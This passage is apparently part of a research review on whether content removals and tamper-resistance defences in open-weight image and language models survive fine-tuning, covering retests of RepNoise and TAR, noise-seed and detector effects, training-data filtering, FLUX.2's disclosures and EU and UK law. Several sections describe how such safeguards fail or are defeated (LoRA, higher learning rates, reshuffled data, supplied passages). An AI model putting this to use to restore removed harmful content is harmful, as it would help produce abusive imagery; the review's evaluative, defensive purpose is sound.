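When trained on pornographic images, a model protected with GIFT produced noisy or failed pictures in samples from up to 2,500 training steps, but it could still learn a safe subject. Surprisingly, a further 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains improved the safe images and also made the model more resistant to pornography. Harmless training weakened many of the removals discussed earlier. Abdalla and colleagues leave the cause of the improved resistance to future work.

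Abdalla and colleagues also report that IMMA combined with ESD failed both to block unsafe content and to preserve safe learning, whereas Zheng and Yeh had found that adding IMMA to ESD halved the nudity. The set-ups differed, and the GIFT paper's evidence consists mainly of sample images. It lists NudeNet among its measures, but the main text contains no nudity counts, so readers can't tell how much better GIFT is.

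### Why harmless customisation suffers

Harmful and harmless pictures contain mostly the same things. Gao and colleagues pointed to skin as a harmless concept that helps a model relearn nudity. The same overlap hinders immunisation, because making skin hard to learn also makes portraits and swimwear hard to learn.

Blocking a model from learning a harmful subject can also limit what it learns about a similar harmless one. A simple calculation represents what a trainer has to teach the model about each subject as a vector of length one, with $\rho$ as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the developer blocks all learning along the harmful vector, the remaining part of the harmless vector has squared length $1-\rho^2$, so the harmless subject loses a share $\rho^2$. If the developer blocks only the part of the harmful vector that the harmless subject doesn't use, the harmless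 subject loses nothing, but a share $\rho^2$ of the harmful one can still be learned.

With $\rho = 0.3$, either choice causes a 9% loss, which seems acceptable. With $\rho = 0.9$, the loss is 81%. A real network isn't linear and may be able to separate subjects that overlap heavily in this calculation, but the calculation explains why a method can look harmless when it is tested on unrelated subjects.

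The papers mostly test subjects that have little in common with the immunised content. One of GIFT's examples immunises a model against a plush tortoise and then teaches it a bass guitar. This tests whether an ordinary user can still customise the model, which is the right thing to measure. IMMA's 21-point loss concerns objects the model should already know, and its second ratio can hide a large loss. None of these results covers harder cases, such as a model immunised against nudity that a user wants to train on figure drawings or medical images. In the GIFT paper, Abdalla and colleagues warn that safe images may suffer where their features overlap with unsafe ones.

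GIFT and IMMA also need examples of the harmful content, and both papers focus on one concept at a time, so content as varied as gore would be hard for either method to handle.

### Larger and newer models

Later methods have tried to cover more concepts and longer attacks. MIMA extends IMMA to several concepts at once. CLAMP, from 2026, tries to shape the model so that fine-tuning towards the harmful task makes little progress even over thousands of steps. Li, Wang and colleagues compared both with IMMA on artists' styles, again using Stable Diffusion 1.4. When fine-tuning used the set-up that the defence assumed, average similarity to the style fell by 18% to 24% with IMMA and by 18% to 40% with CLAMP. All three defences weakened substantially, and in some cases stopped working, when fine-tuning used a different one.

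Their study didn't include GIFT or the method of Pan and colleagues, so it's unknown whether those would hold up better. It didn't test nudity or gore either.

SDXL is the largest image model in any of this work, and Pan and colleagues ran only part of their experiments on it because of its complexity. Nobody appears to have published an immunised version of FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, so there is no known demonstration that immunisation works on large transformer-based image models.

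The older methods may not transfer easily to Stable Diffusion 3. IMMA and GIFT direct their protective changes at the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention, so equivalent changes to its shared attention layers would also affect how the model draws. A developer could still apply the same losses to those layers, but would probably have to work harder to preserve the model's ability to draw harmless images.

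## How far can a claim of durability be trusted?

A claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning can be trusted only for the fine-tuning its developers tried, and small changes to the test can reverse the result. The clearest demonstration comes from language models. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the published tests of two defences, and both defences failed under conditions close to the original ones.

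### Two defences that failed a retest

Both defences resemble methods for image models. RepNoise pushes a language model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise, an idea that GIFT also uses. TAR removes knowledge about biological weapons and then trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning, and ResAlign uses a similar kind of training. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had claimed that their method resisted fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps.

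Qi and colleagues started with the released models and the original code. The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

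TAR's test used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing scores about 25%. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original paper, five times each. According to that paper, two of the attacks had left the model at about 25%, and the third had raised its score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

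Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used one. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning once the questions were put in the model's usual chat format. A later version fixed this but handled harmless biology questions badly. Part of TAR's apparent durability came from numerical instability. The first steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, which probably broke the model, and an attack that avoided the instability recovered most of the knowledge.

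TAR's developers found that LoRA largely defeated the defence, but their main table gave the average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%. That would look like a success, even though anyone who used LoRA could get the knowledge back.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which modifications a defence should withstand, then test it with attacks designed specifically to defeat it. They also recommend repeated runs with different random seeds, well-tested attack code and a broad check for side effects. They compare this to safe ratings, where "TL-15" means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Content removal could be rated in a similar way, for instance as keeping nudity below 5% of images after 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning or LoRA training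 on harmless photographs.

A rating like that would be useful even if a determined attacker could restore the removed content. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns whether ordinary users will weaken a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether anyone can remove it. They accept that protection against accidents is progress, provided the developer doesn't present it as security.

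### Retests of image-model defences

The closest equivalent for image models is the study of IMMA and CLAMP by Li, Wang and colleagues. A higher learning rate was one of the changes to fine-tuning that weakened these defences. It helped the protected models learn the blocked styles but made little difference to the unprotected ones, so the gap between them shrank.

Li, Wang and colleagues tried to prepare both defences for the higher learning rate by using the attacker's rate in the simulated fine-tuning, but this didn't restore the protection. Simulating the right attack is therefore not always enough, at least for artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

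Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of ResAlign's durability. The weaker results for Meta-Unlearning and IMMA came from teams with rival methods, who had little reason to find the best settings for a competitor's method.

### Passing with one noise and failing with another

The same prompt produces a different picture when the model starts from different noise, but many tests use only one fixed noise per prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured the failures such tests miss. They ran 200 nudity prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 after various removals, first with the benchmark's fixed noise and then with 20 random ones, and counted failures with the detector Open-NSFW2.

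The last column of the table covers only the prompts that passed with the fixed noise. It gives the percentage of images with nudity when those prompts ran with other noises.

| Removal | Failures, fixed noise (%) | Failures, 20 noises (%) | Nudity from prompts that had passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
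| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |

The first two columns are similar, so a single noise per prompt gives a reasonable estimate of a model's overall failure rate. It says much less about whether a particular prompt is safe. With ESD, someone who took a prompt that had passed and tried 20 new noises would have up to a 77% chance of seeing nudity at least once. (The figure is exactly 77% if every such prompt carries the same 7% risk, and lower if a few prompts carry most of it.)

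Testing more noise samples also makes estimates of low failure rates more precise. SalUn's 2.0% is four failures in 200 images, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

Preference-based removal has the same problem. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts that were not adversarial. It failed on 60 of 200 images with the fixed noise and on 1,245 of 4,000 with 20 noises, about 30% in both cases. But the paper gives no rate for the unmodified model, so the result doesn't show how much nudity DUO removed.

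Komaei Koma and colleagues think the gaps arise because removal methods train on a limited number of random noises, many of which wouldn't have produced the content anyway. To close them, they generate images from 20 candidate noises at each step and train on the four whose images a classifier finds to contain the most nudity. With ESD, this lowered the last figure in the table from 7% to 2%. With DUO, it reduced the failures from 1,245 to 938.

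Komaei Koma and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models after the content was removed, so their study doesn't measure durability. It does show that a durability test has to vary two kinds of randomness. Qi and colleagues varied the order of the examples during fine-tuning, which changes the resulting model. Komaei Koma and colleagues varied the noise at generation, which changes the pictures a fixed model makes.

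### How detector errors distort low rates

Detector errors matter most when harmful images are rare. Take the error rates from the human check by Alam and colleagues, with 10% of safe images flagged and 11% of unsafe ones missed, and suppose 5% of a model's images are really harmful. The share that the detectors flag is then

$$0.05 \times 0.89 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.1395$$

or about 14%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged images are false alarms. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the detectors would flag 11.6%. The second model is two and a half times as safe, but the measured difference is only 2.4 points. With 500 images per model, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

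If $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $b$ the miss rate, the correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

For the first model, this gives $(0.1395 - 0.10)/0.79 = 0.05$, as it should. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of $a$. If about half of the 250 images in the human check were safe, the 10% estimate has a margin of error of roughly five points in either direction. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured 14% would imply a true rate of 11%, while with a rate of 15% the corrected estimate would be negative. A measured 14% is therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 11%.

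The error rates may not apply to the models in the same study. SPQR's detectors flagged only 0.2% of SalUn's images before fine-tuning, which couldn't happen if they wrongly flagged 10% of its safe images. The 250 images were presumably harder to judge than most of those in the benchmark, so correcting a model's result requires people to label a sample of that model's images.

The next table, with data from Komaei Koma and colleagues, gives an idea of how much the choice of judge matters. It shows the percentage of images with nudity according to two detectors and to human annotators, who judged a smaller set of 2,000 images per model. "Selected noises" refers to the remedy described above.

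| Model | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| UCE | 17.2 | 33.5 | 49.7 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 17.3 | 33.0 |
| Receler, selected noises | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| ESD | 5.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| ESD, selected noises | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues say that the human judgements closely match their main automated results. This holds for the ranking of the three plain removals, which is the same in every column, but not for the rates. People found nudity in 24% of ESD's images, while NudeNet found it in 5.3%. If the two sets of images are comparable, NudeNet missed more than three-quarters of the nudity people saw in ESD's images and at least a quarter of what they saw in the unmodified model's. Perhaps the nudity that remains after a removal is less explicit and harder to detect.

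The measured size of an improvement also depends on who or what judges the images. Selecting noises cut Receler's rate by more than half according to both detectors, but by only a third according to people. NudeNet was also used to choose the noises for training, and a model can learn to pass the detector used in its training, so the final test should use a different detector.

Durability tests compare a model with itself, so a detector's false alarms largely cancel if its error rates stay the same. With SPQR's rates, a true rise of 10 points would then be measured as 7.9 points. But fine-tuning often repairs image quality that the removal had damaged, and a detector may recognise a body in a sharp picture that it missed in a distorted one. Some of the content that appears to return could therefore have been there all along. To check for this, human raters should label samples from both before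 and after fine-tuning.

### What a durability test for an image model needs

A test of durability should cover full fine-tuning, cross-attention training and LoRA, each at several learning rates, because a defence that holds against one method can fail against another, as TAR did against LoRA. The tester should change one variable at a time, unlike SPQR, which varied the method and the length of training together.

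Testers should make some runs much longer than those the developer simulated, because a short test can't show whether the protection lasts or only delays the content's return. For the same reason, they should measure the rate of harmful images at several points during each run and plot the results as a curve. Publishing these rates also lets readers check any summary score, which matters because SPQR's published scores don't follow from its stated formula.

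Researchers should repeat each fine-tuning run with different random seeds and test each resulting model with many starting noises. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so security depends on the run that recovers the most removed content. The average better predicts what will happen when someone fine-tunes a model once on holiday photographs. A report should give both, and the average should weight the kinds of attack sensibly, so that twenty variations on one attack don't outweigh two runs of another.

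The worst result needs to be checked, however, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose 20 fine-tuned models all have a true rate of 10%, and the tester measures each on 200 independent images. The highest measured rate will typically be around 14%, although no model is worse than the others. Measuring the worst few models again on new images corrects for this.

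Testers should check image quality before and after fine-tuning, including on harmless subjects close to the removed ones, because a defence that works by breaking the model during fine-tuning also breaks it for harmless users. They should also test for other kinds of harm, since Qi and colleagues found that TAR's model answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused. Where possible, they should run the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the content, to see how much of the content's return is due to new learning.

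A tester can do all this in much less time by working in two stages. Three tuning methods, three learning rates, three sets of images and five seeds make 135 runs. Measuring each run at five points with 4,000 images per point would take 2.7 million images, or about 156 days on one GPU at five seconds per image. With 200 images per point, the first stage takes about eight days. The second stage repeats the five worst combinations with five new seeds and measures each at its worst point with 4,000 images, which adds about six days. Fine-tuning takes additional time, but a university laboratory could manage the total, and a company that can afford to train an image model certainly could.

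## What do developers rely on when they release weights, and what does the law require?

Developers who publish image models rely mainly on filtered training data, safety fine-tuning and licence terms. They rarely report whether these safeguards still work after later fine-tuning. From 2 December 2026, EU law will require reasonable safeguards against two kinds of sexual material. The law's recitals, which explain its rules, don't mention fine-tuning.

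### Leaving the content out of the training data

A developer can filter unwanted pictures out of the training data instead of removing the content from a finished model. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an early example, made filtering look like a poor use of compute. Gandikota and colleagues found that it still produced about three times as many images with exposed body parts as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did after they applied the removal method ESD-u, and it took far more compute to train.

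The comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears. A developer who is already training a new model pays only for the filter. The two versions of Stable Diffusion also use different text encoders, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The count also covers only the models as released, while the question for open weights is what happens after further training.

A practical disadvantage of filtering is that the developer has to decide what to exclude before training begins. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer may not discover a poor filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. If an attempt to remove content after training fails, the developer loses only an afternoon's work.

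### The best controlled evidence

The strongest test of filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Some were trained on ordinary web text and others on the same text without material related to biological weapons. Because the architecture and the amount of training were the same, any difference in durability should come from the filter.

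The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which were 8.42% of the main training documents. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. A stricter version dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. In the last phase of training, the stricter version removed 9.36% of documents, and the version with the classifier removed 4.96%. If the classifier was right, nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase were harmless.

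Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test in which the models never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

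O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the study's attacks. The researchers report a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training.

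The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter more to ordinary users. After training on encyclopedia articles, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is what one would expect if later training can restore suppressed knowledge but not knowledge a model never learned.

### Where filtering stops working

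The 10,000-step attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. The researchers don't claim that this is a lot of training. They argue that good training data may be the real obstacle, because the benchmark they used and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how well the attacks would work with cheaper, worse data.

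The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the tested combinations of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Filtering also doesn't help equally with every kind of content. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues describe a case that fits this explanation less neatly, in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They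 suspect that a lot depends on how the developer filters the data.

O'Brien and colleagues also went beyond filtering and trained models on false biology. They found no convincing improvement, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

### Would it work for pictures?

An equivalent study for images would train two models from scratch, one with a visual category and one without, then fine-tune both alongside a third model that had the category removed after training. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a study. The closest work is the cartoon-character experiment by Creţu and colleagues, but they tested one character and had no matching model that had previously learned it.

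Their model needed only 200 pictures to learn the character, far less than 10,000 steps of biology papers. The two tasks aren't really comparable, since a model can learn what a character looks like without learning a body of technical facts. But nudity and gore are also matters of appearance, which suggests that they too would be quick to add. Training data is also a weaker obstacle for them, because lawful nudes and film gore are not rare, while expert biology texts are expensive to assemble.

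Nudity is also hard to classify as either knowledge or a tendency. Drawing a body accurately takes precise visual knowledge, but filtering works when such knowledge comes from a small, separable part of the training data. Models also learn about bodies from swimwear, statues, paintings and medical pictures, and a developer who removed all of these would have a model that draws people badly. The face of one private individual is much closer to the biology case, because hardly any pictures except those of that person can teach it to a model.

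Finding the pictures is also harder. The first stage in the language study takes little compute, but it depends on words, and the caption of an explicit picture may not mention what it shows. A developer would therefore have to run an image classifier over every picture. If a collection of a billion pictures included 20 million explicit ones and the classifier caught 99% of them, 200,000 would remain. The model would learn less from these scattered pictures than from a concentrated set, but it would still learn something about the category.

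Filtering may still work much better than removal for images, and it doesn't leave behind an intact ability that a few steps of harmless training can reactivate. But the tenfold advantage probably won't carry over unchanged.

### What Black Forest Labs reports

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company combines filtering with removal in FLUX.2, its family of five open-weight models. The company filters several categories of nude and pornographic material from the training data, along with known child sexual abuse material, which it identifies with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. One reason it gives for filtering is that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. It then fine-tunes the model several times to suppress particular concepts.

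An outside firm, Cinder, tested the models before release with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and human reviewers judged the results. The tests covered child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Black Forest Labs reports that safety fine-tuning cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that the released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight image models.

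These figures are useful but relative. The company compares every model with the worst one tested, so a reader can't work out how often FLUX.2 fails. If an early version had failed on 20% of prompts, a 77% reduction would leave a failure rate of 4.6%, and a 98% reduction would leave 0.4%.

The company acknowledges that its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and it names fine-tuning and LoRA as examples. It still expects its safeguards to be harder to get round than those of other models, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing. That is plausible, given the results of filtering in language models, but it is untested. In the study by He and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning partly restored content that UCE had removed from an earlier FLUX model. The company's testers already had the models and 4,000 prompts, so they could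 have fine-tuned each model on harmless photographs and run the prompts again.

According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, the largest model, the download includes filters for prompts and finished images, and the non-commercial licence requires users to run them or review images by hand. The company may contact known users at random to check that they comply. This gives it some influence over businesses, which can be identified, but very little over anonymous people running the model on their own computers.

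Black Forest Labs releases the two smallest FLUX.2 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that does not require users to run a filter. For these two models, nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the safeguards in the weights. The company expects its small models to have the widest local use, and reports that they failed least often in testing.

Gore gets much less attention. The card lists it among the categories Black Forest Labs can filter on its hosted service, where customers can adjust the setting, but the measures the company describes for the weights all concern sexual material.

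FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier image-editing model, had safeguards similar to those of FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes the model as small enough for consumer hardware. According to the copy of its model card in NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, outside testers tried adversarial prompts on 21 versions of the model and its commercial counterpart.

A picture uploaded to an editing model can contain visual information that the developer left out of training. The supplied passage in the language study posed a similar problem. Cinder's tests included uploads partly for this reason, but a test that combines uploads with fine-tuning would be the image version of the language-model attack that no defense withstood.

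### What other developers report

Most other developers report less. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for six image and video models that earlier research had linked to deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion 1, FLUX, Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan mention choosing training data for safety, in one to three sentences each. None of the documentation mentions training the model to resist tampering, testing it under fine-tuning, releasing it in stages or tracing modified copies.

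Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. Their table can also understate what a company has done. For FLUX, they relied on a technical report, but the model card for the same release describes more measures. They selected the models in autumn 2025, so the table doesn't cover this year's releases.

Of the ten widely downloaded language models in the same survey, only gpt-oss came with a published test of adversarial fine-tuning before release. So a company can run such tests, but image developers haven't adopted the practice.

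### What researchers recommend

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models. For removal, they suggest training against a much wider range of tampering than current methods do, and perhaps building in resistance during the original training instead of adding it at the end. They acknowledge that methods applied after training may be fundamentally limited. For language models, the best defences that outside teams have tested last only a few hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

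They want developers to routinely test models under tampering, including by methods other than fine-tuning. Merging two models, pruning weights or storing them at lower precision can also weaken a safeguard, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes. Nobody yet knows which attacks a tester has to include and which are redundant.

A developer can also stage the release, letting a limited group use the model first and watching for misuse before deciding whether to publish the weights. In one version, the developer keeps some of the network's layers on its own server, so nobody outside has the whole model. This works poorly for image generation because the user's machine and the server would have to exchange data at every denoising step. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

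Researchers would like to be able to trace models after release. A watermark in the weights could identify a copy, but current watermarks can disappear when someone fine-tunes or merges the model. Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but covering every model on a large sharing platform would take millions of comparisons. If tracing worked at that scale, a platform could find all of a model's descendants and check whether removed content had returned, even in copies whose owners don't know that anything was removed.

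Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also observe that companies have little commercial incentive to research safeguards for models they give away. Legal requirements could give companies a stronger incentive to do this research.

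### What the EU will prohibit

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. They take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

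Both are much narrower than the categories in removal research. The recitals exclude cartoonish depictions and nude pictures that don't show an identifiable person, and the rules don't cover gore. A developer can therefore publish a model that draws nude fictional adults without breaking these rules, but has to consider what the same model does with a photograph of a real person.

A provider, who puts a system on the market, breaks the rules if the system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks them if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A deployer, who uses a system, breaks the rules only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

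Releasing a model free of charge doesn't exempt a company. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Companies outside the EU also count as providers if they offer a system there. But the act covers market supply only as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a model may fall outside it. The act also doesn't count people who use AI privately as deployers, though other laws, including criminal law, still apply to them.

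The prohibitions may not cover weights released on their own. They apply to AI systems, which the act defines separately from general-purpose AI models, and weights are arguably only a model until someone adds the software to run them. But the recitals on what a provider must do about misuse expressly mention open-source releases, and FLUX.2 comes with code and filters that make it look much like a system.

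### Do the EU rules cover safeguards in the weights?

European Union law addresses safeguards in the weights only indirectly, through a list of possible safeguards in the recitals. Two of them, data cleaning and refusal training, change the weights. The others, such as prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection, mostly operate outside the model. Nothing in the list requires developers to build a safeguard into the weights.

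The more important passage concerns circumvention. To be adequate, safeguards should match the state of the art. They should also demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A detachable filter does poorly by that standard, so for open releases the passage seems to push developers towards safeguards in the weights, though it doesn't mention weights.

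How much the law requires of developers depends on what counts as a significant modification. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning on a collected dataset probably would count. Loading an add-on that someone else trained takes only a few clicks, but it changes every layer the add-on touches. The recitals don't settle whether the user's effort or the change to the model matters. If effort matters, developers would have to consider add-ons made by other people, which the published durability studies barely cover.

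A company that fine-tunes a public model on harmless images, such as its own product photographs, and sells the result under its own name is likely to be a provider too. If the training has brought removed content back, the company may unknowingly be offering a system whose prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible. The studies of benign fine-tuning make it harder to argue that the company could not have foreseen this.

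Providers must also correct reported misuse. The recitals take into account how a model is released, which is sensible because nobody can recall published weights. A developer can still fix the next version, ask platforms to take down harmful copies and warn users.

Testers also need legal protection. Under the recitals, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is a legitimate reason to use a system that could produce child sexual abuse material, but only where national law gives testers a defence. Researchers who test whether this material returns after fine-tuning therefore can't assume that good intentions are enough. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in, which is safer but leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to the real material.

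### What UK law targets

UK law concentrates on people who build or adapt a model for abuse. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison and the offence will apply throughout the UK.

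The law may not be in force yet. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) said the act would take effect on 29 June 2026, but the official online text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* was still labelled "Prospective" in late August.

The wording closely fits adversarial fine-tuning, because someone who trains a public model to produce this material has adapted it for that use and commits the offence before generating any images. Possession matters just as much for open weights, because anyone who knowingly keeps a copy of a restored model takes a legal risk. An ordinary image model doesn't obviously meet the description, even if its safeguards are weak, because nobody made or adapted it for abuse. The same should hold for a model that regained the removed content during harmless training, although courts have yet to interpret the wording.

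Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate pictures of people. It covers making, adapting and supplying the tools, and the maximum sentence is three years, according to the law firm Lawtons.

A ban on possession could apply to people who test models, since they may have to hold a dangerous one to study it. The government's plans for the legislation included defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. They also let ministers authorise chosen organisations to hold such generators for purposes like testing what models can do. A university group without that permission would be taking a serious risk if it fine-tuned a model to find out whether this content comes back.
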